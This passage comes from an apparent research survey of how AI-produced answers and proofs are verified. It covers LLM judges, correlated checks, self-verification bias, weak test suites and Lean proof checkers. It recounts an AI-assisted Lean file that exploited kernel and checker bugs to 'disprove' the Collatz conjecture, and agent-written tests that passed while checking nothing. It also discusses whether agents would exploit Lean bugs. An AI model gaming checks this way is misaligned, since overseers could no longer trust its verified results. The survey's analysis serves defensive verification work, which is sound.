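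The common rule of giving the hardest tasks the most attempts can therefore waste most of the budget. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) compared such rules with the best possible division of attempts when the system could not check its answers as it went. When the model could solve most tasks, the best of the published rules achieved at least half of the possible gain over an even division. On hard sets of tasks, it achieved at most 13%, even though Bae gave it the true solve rates.

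If a verifier can confirm each success, the system can stop working on solved problems and choose what to try next. Bae found that this choice helped only when the system had good information about which problems were solvable. On the hardest set, using a related model's past results on the same problems raised the share of problems solved from 14% to 27%, at an average of 16 attempts per problem.

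These gains required a very low false-accept rate. On problem sets with average solve rates of 1% to 9%, wrongly rejecting 20% of right answers made little difference. But a false-accept rate of 2% cut the gain by about 40%, and 5% nearly eliminated it. At the 5% rate, if the model cannot solve a problem, there is a 56% chance that the verifier will accept a wrong answer within 16 attempts, and the system will then mark the problem as solved and move on.

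### Checking one answer several times

If false acceptances limit success, an obvious remedy is to check each answer more than once and submit it only if every check accepts it. The benefit is easiest to calculate in odds, the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Before any check, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*). Among accepted answers, right ones occur in proportion to *tp* and wrong ones in proportion to *f*(1 − *p*), so the odds become

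p / (1 − p) × t / f

*Odds Law* proves that each further check an answer passes multiplies the odds that it is right by *t*/*f* again, provided that the checks are independent among right answers and among wrong ones. For example, if we know an answer is wrong, learning that one check accepted it must not change the probability that the next will. If half the answers are right, *t* is 90% and *f* is 10%, then passing one, two and three checks raises the odds from 1 to 9, 81 and 729, and reliability from 50% to 90%, 98.8% and 99.9%. Very few checks would then be enough for almost any purpose.

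In practice, some wrong answers are much harder to detect than others, so Han gives each wrong answer its own probability α of passing a check. The share of wrong answers that pass all *k* checks is then the average of α^*k*. When α varies, this average is larger than *f*^*k* for *k* above one, because the wrong answers that pass earlier checks tend to have a higher α and so are more likely to pass later ones.

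Han illustrates this with simulated data in which half the answers are wrong. The verifier accepts every right answer and, on average, 30% of wrong ones. The correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3. The table's second column, calculated from Han's formulas, gives the false-accept rate among the wrong answers that reach each check.

| Check | Wrong answers reaching it that pass | Reliability if checks were independent | Actual reliability |
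|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 74% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 86% | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After five checks, 4.7% of the submitted answers are wrong, about 20 times the share expected if the checks were independent. Further checks help in this example, but slowly. Once the number of checks is large, doubling it cuts the remaining errors to about a third. If the checks were independent, doubling them would roughly square the error rate, for example from 1% to 0.01%.

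A blind spot stops the improvement altogether. Suppose half the answers are wrong and the verifier never catches 5% of those. Even after unlimited checks, the surviving answers consist of all the right ones, which are 50% of the total, and the undetectable wrong ones, which are 2.5%. Reliability stops at 50 / 52.5 = 95.2%. With a share *b* of wrong answers in the blind spot, the general limit is

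p / (p + (1 − p)b)

Generating better answers raises this limit, as does adding a verifier that misses different errors. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) estimates that combining several verifiers can greatly reduce the errors that remain, but this takes many more resources because every question needs a call to each verifier. Auditing a random sample of answers with a perfect verifier takes far fewer resources but removes fewer errors.

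Han tested the theory only on simulated data, but Iyengar's data from eight language models acting as judges support its main assumption. On MATH-500, a judge picked at random accepted 51% of wrong answers. If all wrong answers had been equally likely to pass, about 15% of them would have passed at least six of the eight judges, but a third did.

Two verdicts on each wrong answer are enough to estimate the correlation. Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 of the answering model's own wrong answers twice, accepting 300 on each pass and 153 on both passes. The correlation is (0.153 − 0.3²) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.3, as in Han's example.

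Estimating the size of a blind spot takes many more verdicts. Han simulated one verifier that always accepted 10% of the wrong answers and another that accepted those same answers with probability 97% on each check. Unlimited checks would bring reliability to 91% with the first verifier and 100% with the second. The two looked almost identical after five verdicts per answer, and telling them apart took about 50.

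### When another check does harm

So far we have assumed that repeated checks accept every right answer. Real verifiers also reject some right answers, so if an answer must pass every check, each added check may reject a right one. An extra check improves reliability only if right answers that passed the earlier checks are more likely to pass it than wrong answers that did.

In another of Han's simulations, the verifier accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, and both rates vary from answer to answer. One check gives a reliability of 69.0%, and five give 78.7%, the maximum. Right answers that passed the first five checks have a 76.5% chance of passing the sixth, and wrong ones have a 77.7% chance, so the sixth check removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. After 20 checks, reliability falls to 62.3%, although the independence formula predicts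 almost 100%.

The average rates do not reveal this danger, since *t* is more than twice *f* here. If a smaller share of right answers than of wrong answers passes nearly every time, adding checks will eventually make the system worse. Han's rule puts the turning point for this simulation at 4.3, so five checks are best even with unlimited resources.

New attempts make a system more likely to submit an answer, but they don't make the accepted answers more reliable. The limit on success derived earlier applies to a system with unlimited attempts, and it still depends on *t*. In this simulation, the first answer to pass a single check is right 69% of the time, compared with 77% if the verifier accepted every right answer. Han suggests that a system can avoid this loss of reliability if it can write new answers, since rejecting a right one then only means trying again, but that seems too optimistic.

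A majority vote among checks has a different weakness. If an error passes 75% of single checks, a majority vote among many independent checks will almost always accept it, by Condorcet's theorem. If ten independent checks all had to accept the answer, the error would get through only about 6% of the time.

Iyengar gives the exact condition for when such a vote does harm. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true-accept and false-accept rates of one check, and T_k and F_k those of a majority of *k* checks. The limit on success with *k* checks is pT_k / (pT_k + (1 − p)F_k), which falls whenever the ratio of false to true acceptances rises. A majority of *k* checks therefore lowers the limit if

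F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁

A majority vote over repeated checks can accept more wrong answers and still raise the share of accepted answers that are right. In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of answers are right. Of the wrong answers, 60% have a 75% chance of passing each check, and the rest have a 5% chance. One check accepts 47% of wrong answers, and a majority vote over very many checks accepts 60%. If the checks always accept 90% of the right answers and never accept the other 10%, voting doesn't change how many right answers are accepted, and the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 56% to 50%. If every right answer instead has a 60% chance of passing each check, voting raises the true-accept rate from 60% to 100%, and that share rises from 46% to 53%.

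With real judges, the outcome depended on the questions. On MATH-500, replacing one judge with a majority vote of nine met the condition for harm, because it multiplied false acceptances by 1.05 and true acceptances by only 1.03. But the measured success rate barely changed, by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, nine judges accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones than one judge did, and success rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidate answers and 4.8 points with 64.

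Even a check that helps may be a poor use of the budget. In Iyengar's comparison, each call to a judge cost as much as writing another answer. On GPQA, always using nine judges scored 3.8 points below the best plan for the same money, and always using one judge scored 2.6 points below it.

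## Which errors one model catches in another's work

So far we have treated a verifier's true-accept and false-accept rates as fixed. When the verifier is a language model, both rates depend on the task, which model wrote the answer, and what the verifier can consult besides the answer.

### When checking is easier than producing

People often justify AI checkers by saying that it is easier to check an answer than to produce one. This is true for some tasks. Finding the two prime factors of 2,021,027 by hand takes well over a hundred trial divisions, but a single multiplication confirms that 1,009 × 2,003 is right. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits, however long it took to solve.

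For other tasks, checking an answer is no easier than producing one. To judge whether a reaction yields a certain compound, a checker needs much the same chemistry as the person who answered. Nobody can confirm a forecast of inflation in 2030 until 2030, however much economics they know. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2026) therefore treats the advantage of checking as something to measure for each kind of claim, not as a general law.

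In practice, a task is verifiable if it meets three conditions. A checker must be able to tell whether an answer is right. The check must be cheap and fast enough to run on every answer that needs it. And the check must use evidence that the answer's author did not supply, such as a fresh calculation, the cited document or the result of running a program.

Suppose a model quotes a court ruling in support of an argument. A reviewer that reads only the model's text can judge whether the quotation sounds plausible, but invented quotations often do. A reviewer that opens the ruling can check whether the quotation is real. It may still be unable to tell whether the ruling supports the argument, because that can take as much legal knowledge as writing the argument did. So a reviewer may be able to verify only some of the claims in an answer.

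*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared tasks directly, using 37 models and nine sets of questions. One model answered each question, and a verifier read both, reasoned in writing and labelled the answer correct or incorrect. The researchers measured the gain from verification as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right. If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of its accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. This is also the most that unlimited new attempts could add. In a test with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per question, this measure predicted the real improvement well.

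The gains were larger for mathematics problems, Sudoku and a type of logic puzzle than for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) or answering questions about science, social science and common sense. A matrix product can be checked without recomputing it, although Lu and colleagues say there is no shortcut. To check that A × B = C, Freivalds' algorithm picks a random column *x* of zeros and ones and compares A(B*x*) with C*x*. For grids with *n* rows and columns, this takes about 3*n*² multiplications instead of *n*³, and it exposes a wrong product at least half the time. With ten random columns, the chance of missing an error is less than one in a thousand. A task that is easy to check in principle can therefore still be hard for a verifier that simply repeats the calculation.

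### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

Lu and colleagues also found that models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checking those of other models in the same family, and most from checking those of other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family than weaker models did, but slightly fewer from other families.

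The comparison of gains probably exaggerates the advantage of mixing families. A verifier can add at most 10 points to a model that is right 90% of the time, but up to 50 to one that is right half the time. When a strong model checks other families, many of the answers come from weaker models, which have more room to improve. Strong reasoning models also tend to check their work as they go. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. So the errors left in a Qwen3 answer have usually survived one check by the same model.

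Weaker models also make errors that are easier to spot. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models checked each other's answers to about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. To compare the models that wrote the answers fairly, it measured how often errors were caught using only questions that every model had sometimes got wrong. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

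Qwen2.5's false-accept rate rose from 32% for Llama's answers to 83% for Qwen3's. If it accepted every right answer, its approval would roughly triple the odds that a Llama answer was right, but raise the odds for a Qwen3 answer by only a fifth. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer, so their similarity may explain part of the difference. But Zhou and colleagues found the same trend for nearly all verifiers and in all three subjects.

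Their explanation is that weak models contradict themselves or make visible mistakes. A strong model more often makes one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasons consistently from it, so its solution looks correct.

Zhou and colleagues also found that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. This works on easy problems, but on hard ones the verifier runs the same risk of error as a solver. Verifiers rejected more correct answers on hard problems, and 39.1% of these rejections involved a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

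A better verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty. When strong models wrote the answers, replacing a small verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o added little. It may therefore be cheaper to check a weaker model's answers better than to pay for a stronger model. With GPT-4o as the verifier, the gap between two Gemma 2 models of different sizes shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5 on a set of fairly easy problems. Across whole subjects, verification typically closed 30–50% of such gaps.

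### Do models favour their own mistakes?

An experiment that tests whether models are biased towards their own errors has to account for both lenient verifiers and convincing mistakes. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verification Mirage*, using questions about medical images. Six models each judged wrong answers from all six, in a new conversation and without being told which model had written them. The researchers then used a statistical model to separate the effects of each verifier's general leniency, how easily each writer's errors passed, and whether the verifier and the writer were the same model.

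All six verifiers were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high as for other models' wrong answers. A verifier that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept 78% of its own at the lower end of this range and 93% at the upper end. When the models checked only their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average.

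The size of this effect may not carry over to other work, because these were small models working on a difficult visual task. Jin and colleagues found that verifiers accepted far more wrong answers on that task than on general image questions. A larger model isn't necessarily a safer judge of its own answers. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that self-checking improved from a smaller Qwen model to a larger one, but that a DeepSeek model about as large as the larger Qwen was not equally reliable.

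Liu's panel chose among candidate solutions by solving each problem separately, without seeing the candidates. It did better on all seven benchmarks than a model judging its own candidates, whether Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote them. Part of the advantage may come from the method, since panel members could not be persuaded by a wrong solution they never saw.

### Checking difficult proofs

A mathematical proof in ordinary language is a harder test, because every step must be right. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, and human experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. They marked 780 steps wrong, counting any step that was false, insufficiently justified or dependent on an earlier mistake.

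The best of the 29 verifiers, GPT-5, had a balanced accuracy of 86.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected, so random guessing scores 50%. Weak verifiers accepted nearly everything. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps and 86% of the wrong ones. It also passed about four in five solutions that contained an error, even though catching one wrong step was enough to reject a solution.

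One verifier accepted a general claim that the solution had proved for only one input. A reader following the argument line by line can easily miss this kind of error, because each line may be true and the error is an omission.

Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking was still easier than solving. For most problems, each of the three models judged more of its own steps correctly than it had got right. But this is easy to achieve, because a verifier that accepts every step already judges as many correctly as the model got right, and one that rejects more wrong steps than right ones does better.

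A model's own errors were not always the hardest for it to catch. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini's solutions than in either of the other writers' solutions, so GPT-5 was better at finding its own mistakes than Gemini's. The evidence is limited to three writers, but it suggests that choosing a verifier from another company does not remove the need to measure how well it catches the errors in question.

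Giving a verifier more time to reason helped much more than asking it repeatedly. Reasoning at length raised the open model gpt-oss-20B from 59.7 to 70.9 on a score that combines the same two rates. A majority vote among up to 16 of its quick judgments made hardly any difference.

### Combining weak verifiers

A group of weak verifiers can be useful if the system relies more on the accurate ones. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system built on this idea. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. Up to 33 verifiers then scored the answers. These included models trained to score answers and ordinary models acting as judges.

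Weaver's chosen answer was right 87.7% of the time on average, compared with 72.2% for a majority vote among the 100 answers and 69.1% for a plain average of the scores from ten highly ranked scoring models. At least one of the 100 answers was right on 91.9% of questions, so Weaver chose a right answer on most of the questions that had one.

The method's main difficulty is estimating each verifier's accuracy with very few marked answers. It does this from how often the verifiers agree. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimate from a small marked sample. If two verifiers' mistakes are independent, the covariance of their verdicts, a measure of how far they agree beyond chance, is

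Cov₁₂ = p(1 − p) × (t₁ − f₁) × (t₂ − f₂)

Three verifiers form three pairs, and each pair gives one equation, which is enough to find each verifier's difference between *t* and *f*. Suppose half the answers are right and the differences are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The covariances are then 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02, and solving the equations recovers the differences exactly. Weaver fits many such equations at once, discards the poorest verifiers and gives the more accurate ones more weight.

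Shared errors distort this calculation. If the first two verifiers also share a blind spot that doubles their covariance to 0.12, the equations give 0.85, 0.57 and 0.14. The method then overrates the two verifiers that make the same mistakes and underrates the third, which could have corrected them. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that adding verifiers brought diminishing gains, which they attribute to errors that the verifiers share on hard questions.

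Weighting helped because the verifiers differed greatly in quality, with success rates up to 37.5 points apart. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, weighting the votes hardly helped. The size of Weaver's advantage is uncertain. Saad-Falcon and colleagues explored fitting separate weights to easy and hard questions, but they grouped the questions by how many of the sampled answers were correct, which a user without an answer key would have to guess. How a system combines its verifiers evidently matters a great deal. Weaver scored 72.1% on GPQA, while the score combining many weak verifiers in Iyengar's data picked a right answer only about 43% of the time.

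### A second look or new evidence

Models sometimes miss errors that they can recognise. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed the same mistake either in a model's own earlier output or in the user's message. It reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5% across 14 models that do not reason at length before answering. The blind spot refers to mistakes that a model corrected in the user's message but not in its own output. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

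This suggests that a simple remedy is to start a new conversation and show the model only the finished work. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this by planting 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then having the same model review them. A review in a new conversation found 27.1% of the errors, and a first review in the original conversation found 28.3%. The new-conversation review raised fewer false alarms, but its overall score was not significantly better than that of the first review. It was clearly better than a second review in the original conversation, which found 22.7%. Song first reported a wider advantage but narrowed the claim after finding that the records of one run were unreliable.

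In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song added reviewers from other developers. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may only reflect that GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work.

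A fresh conversation removes the earlier reasoning, which may be misleading, but the model's knowledge and habits stay the same. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, models that answered a question again without seeing their original wrong answer gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time. *QED* (2026) describes a system that writes mathematical proofs. Even in separate calls, a model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, so the developers switched to a more independent check.

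Asking one verifier the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal the errors it consistently misses. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) tried to estimate false-accept rates from how often a verifier accepted the same plan when asked several times. The estimates were too low in all eight tests with Qwen models, by 16 to 31 percentage points.

Gutiérrez gives a formula for the errors that remain after a group of verifiers has checked a set of claims. Let *q* be the share of claims that are wrong at the start and *b* the share of those errors that lie in a blind spot common to the whole group. Let *d* be the chance that at least one verifier notices any other error, and *r* the chance that someone then fixes or removes it. If the repairs introduce no new errors, the remaining error rate is

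q × (b + (1 − b)(1 − rd))

Suppose 20% of claims are wrong, a quarter of the errors lie in the blind spot, and each verifier independently catches 60% of the rest. If every error they catch gets fixed, one verifier reduces the error rate to 11%, three reduce it to 6%, and no number of verifiers can reduce it below 5%. Now suppose the verifiers can look up sources, and this shrinks the blind spot to 5% of errors. Three verifiers then reduce the error rate to 2.2%, even if they are no better at catching other errors.

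New evidence can come from the original material. Jin and colleagues improved self-checking by having the model re-examine the image for one specific detail. The model answers the question a second time without access to its first answer. If the two answers disagree, it writes a neutral question about the feature that would distinguish them, such as which side of an X-ray shows a shadow. In a new conversation, the model answers that question from the image, without access to either earlier answer. It then decides which of the two answers the observation supports.

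This method accepted about 40% of wrong answers and 62% of right ones. The best competing method, in which the model described the image before seeing the proposed answer, accepted 59% of wrong answers and 74% of right ones. Acceptance by the new method was therefore stronger evidence that an answer was right, but the method also rejected more right answers. In a loop where models revised their answers five times, ordinary self-checking lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6%. With the new method, accuracy was 41.3%, so it prevented the decline but barely improved the answers.

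A code reviewer can read the rest of the program or run it, and OpenAI reports that both abilities helped its reviewer find more real problems and raise fewer false alarms. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) likewise describes reviews with access to the whole codebase as much better than reviews of the change alone. The same model writes and reviews the code at OpenAI, so a model can usefully check its own work when it gets new information. Neither account is an independent test, and Trębacz's figure of over 80% positive reactions from developers is weak evidence of how many bugs the reviewer missed.

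Other tools give the verifier facts to compare with the answer. *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026) lets a judge search the web for how a software function behaves before scoring an explanation. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) has a model write small programs to check answers and revise them after seeing which right answers they rejected and which wrong ones they accepted.

Some checks don't need a second model. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) tests mathematical statements mechanically while a model is still reasoning. Intervening corrected 21–51% of the wrong answers in which these checks detected a violation. The checks can also reject a valid step because they don't account for the problem's assumptions. For example, √(*x*²) = *x* is false in general but true when *x* is a length.

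## What tests and proof checkers guarantee

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Passing a test suite therefore shows only that the program gave the expected results on those inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, so even a large suite tries only a tiny share of them. Donaldson (2026) repeats Edsger Dijkstra's remark that tests can reveal bugs but never prove there are none.

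Passing tests can put an upper bound on a program's failure rate, provided the tester draws the inputs at random from the operational profile. A program with failure rate *q* passes *N* independent tests with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*N*, so *N* passes rule out a higher failure rate with 95% confidence. For 200 tests, the bound is 1.5%. A program that fails on 1% of inputs passes 200 tests 13% of the time, which is how the worst program in Knight and Leveson's experiment could get through its 200 acceptance tests.

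Random inputs seldom reach unusual cases. Yamashita (2026), in *I checked Clojure's core with Lean and differential testing*, examined code that users of the Clojure programming language have relied on for many years. One method was differential testing, which runs two programs on the same inputs and looks for disagreements, so nobody has to write down the expected results. Three million operations on the main structure behind Clojure's maps produced no mismatch. But using all the methods together, Yamashita found 17 apparently unreported bugs in the code around such structures, including one in the part that handles different keys with the same hash (a number computed from the key).

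A test suite can also look thorough while checking very little. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, describes a project in which AI agents wrote both programs and tests. One agent's test passed because its file names were wrong and it compared no files. A reviewer then used mutation testing on another program, introducing 18 small errors to see whether the agents' tests would detect them. The tests missed 15, including three that could have led the system to certify false claims, for example by confusing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The project has since added 101 tests, which catch all 18 errors.

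Weak tests are a bigger problem when a model writes the program, because its mistakes are often plausible enough to pass them, as happened with many of GPT-4o's mistakes on HumanEval. Even perfect tests of a program's output would miss much of what its maintainers care about, such as whether they can read the code and change it later.

### How a proof checker works

A proof can cover every input at once. One line of algebra, 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), proves that the sum of two even numbers is always even, which no number of examples could establish. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This checking takes so many steps that a computer generally does it. Lean, the system most popular among mathematicians, checks a proof in four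 stages.

1. Someone writes the statement in Lean's language, using definitions such as "even" from a library. The main library, Mathlib, has over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems.
2. A person or a model writes a proof, usually as a series of short commands that leave the details to Lean.
3. Lean's front end expands these commands into a complete argument with every step explicit.
4. A small program, the kernel, checks each step against the rules of the logic and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.

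Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on, which are statements accepted without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. The list is worth checking because an extra axiom could assume the very result being proved. It also shows whether a proof relies on "sorry", a placeholder that lets unfinished proofs compile.

A proof checker's kernel can check a proof without anyone having to trust whoever wrote it, which makes this kind of check well suited to AI. Formal proofs used to take too much work for most purposes. Donaldson gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel whose 8,700 lines of code needed about 165,000 lines of proof. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 years of human work, according to Hales. In 2026, Anthropic's models produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

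Nobody will read a proof of 13 million lines, so confidence in it depends on whether it proves the intended statement and whether the proof checker's kernel is correct. For software, it also depends on whether the program that runs matches the one in the proof.

### Whether the statement is the right one

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean, gives a version that looks right but has "natural numbers" in place of "positive whole numbers". This version is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

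A mistake in the specification that makes the statement false would be noticed, because a sound kernel accepts no proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

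A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena reports that in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

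Checking a statement can take a lot of work. The AI company Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of one kind of algebraic structure. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. According to the blog post, the strongest evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. This is reasonable for a classification, because leaving a group off the list would normally make the theorem false. A successful proof would be much weaker evidence if a wrong definition could make the statement trivial.

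Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may follow a different argument from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations. A model that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the translation, so it can replace a faulty step with one that works. Lean's acceptance therefore doesn't show that the written proof is correct. This objection gives no reason to doubt the theorem itself, which needs only one valid proof.

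### The Collatz case

The Collatz conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI help, that appeared to disprove the conjecture. The file contained no placeholder for a missing proof step, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written separately in another programming language.

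The disproof was false. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator and lead developer, explains why both checkers accepted it. The official kernel failed to check part of one complicated kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated fault that made it accept a certain kind of invalid expression. The file put an expression of that kind in the part the kernel didn't check.

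On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. Nanoda's fault was already public, and its developer had fixed it a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have caught the error. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

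An ordinary proof could not have triggered the kernel's bug by accident, because Lean's front end catches the error. The file had to use Lean's programming features to send the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura rejects the suggestion to restrict these features, because an attacker could bypass the front end in other ways, so the kernel must reject bad proofs by itself. The Lean (2026) release notes add that the exploit also worked against Comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

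The second checker still made the deception harder, because the file needed two different faults at once. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI model specialized in cybersecurity to search the kernel for more mistakes. The model found several, and nanoda caught all of them. Later Lean release notes list kernel bugs that could have let a false proof past Comparator unless the user also ran an outside checker such as nanoda.

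A third checker, lean4lean, would have added no protection because it had the same bug as the official kernel. Its developer had carried over the kernel's design for this kind of definition, and Lean's catalogue of checkers describes it as "not really an independent implementation". Two faults were therefore enough to get approval from all three checkers. As in N-version programming, programs with different names, written in different languages, can still share faults.

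Paulson (2026), who developed the rival system Isabelle, drew a harsher conclusion in *Why is it all in the kernel?* He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Selsam's results, published two days later, partly answer this, although they came from a deliberate search for bugs and not from a false theorem that somebody believed. Paulson also criticized Lean's kernel for doing too much. Isabelle builds complicated definitions outside the kernel from a few simple rules, so a mistake there cannot create a contradiction. The Collatz bug supports his argument, since it was in the code for a complicated kind of definition.

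### Checkers with their own proofs

Lean's developers responded by proving a checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the checker, con-leche, which Claude wrote under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The correctness proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from ordinary set theory, so its method cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent.

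The official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, so the argument is slightly circular. Con-leche could be wrong because of this only if it had a fault and its proof happened to exploit a fault in the kernel. A bug in the compiler, which turns source code into a program the computer can run, could also cause errors. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, which uses a different compiler, and prove that the translation follows the same method. A compiler bug would probably affect only one of the two versions.

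Breitner (2026) thought the fear that AI agents would cheat in this way was still theoretical. He writes in *Riemann con leche* that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. However, AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and the number people found in Lean and its checkers rose sharply for a while in 2026.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero of the function is a complex number with real part ½.

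The formal statement takes a few lines and was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published the results of these checks within a day:

| Check | Problem it would reveal | Result |
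|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Missing or broken parts | No errors |
| List the axioms | A hidden assumption | Only the three standard ones |
| Compare Mathlib with the official copy | An altered definition | Identical |
| Compare the theorem with a separate copy of the statement | A proof of something else | Match |
| Recheck every file with the official kernel | An invalid step | All accepted |
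| Check the exported proof with nanoda | A fault in the official kernel | Accepted |
| Check the exported proof with con-leche | A fault in the kernel or in Lean's logic | Accepted |

Compiling alone would not have been enough to show that the proof was correct. In September, the security company Trail of Bits had shown that a flaw in Lean's text handling, outside the kernel, could make a short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear correct. According to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the flaw affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile Alpöge's files. Nanoda and con-leche avoided this risk by reading an exported copy of the proof, a plain data file that cannot run code.

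The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Dozens of people had compiled the files and obtained the same exported proof, and two separate tools had confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) recompiled and rechecked everything on a different university's computers and found no errors.

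These checks all involved Claude, which helped find the proof, wrote con-leche, and ran the checks for both Sutherland and Rubinstein. Its involvement would have been a serious common cause of error if the evidence had been Claude's opinion of the proof. But nanoda came from a different author, and Sutherland published the files and commands so that anyone could repeat the checks without Claude.

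The theorem was certain before mathematicians could follow the argument. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's draft guide to the proof was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove.

### Whether the running program matches the proof

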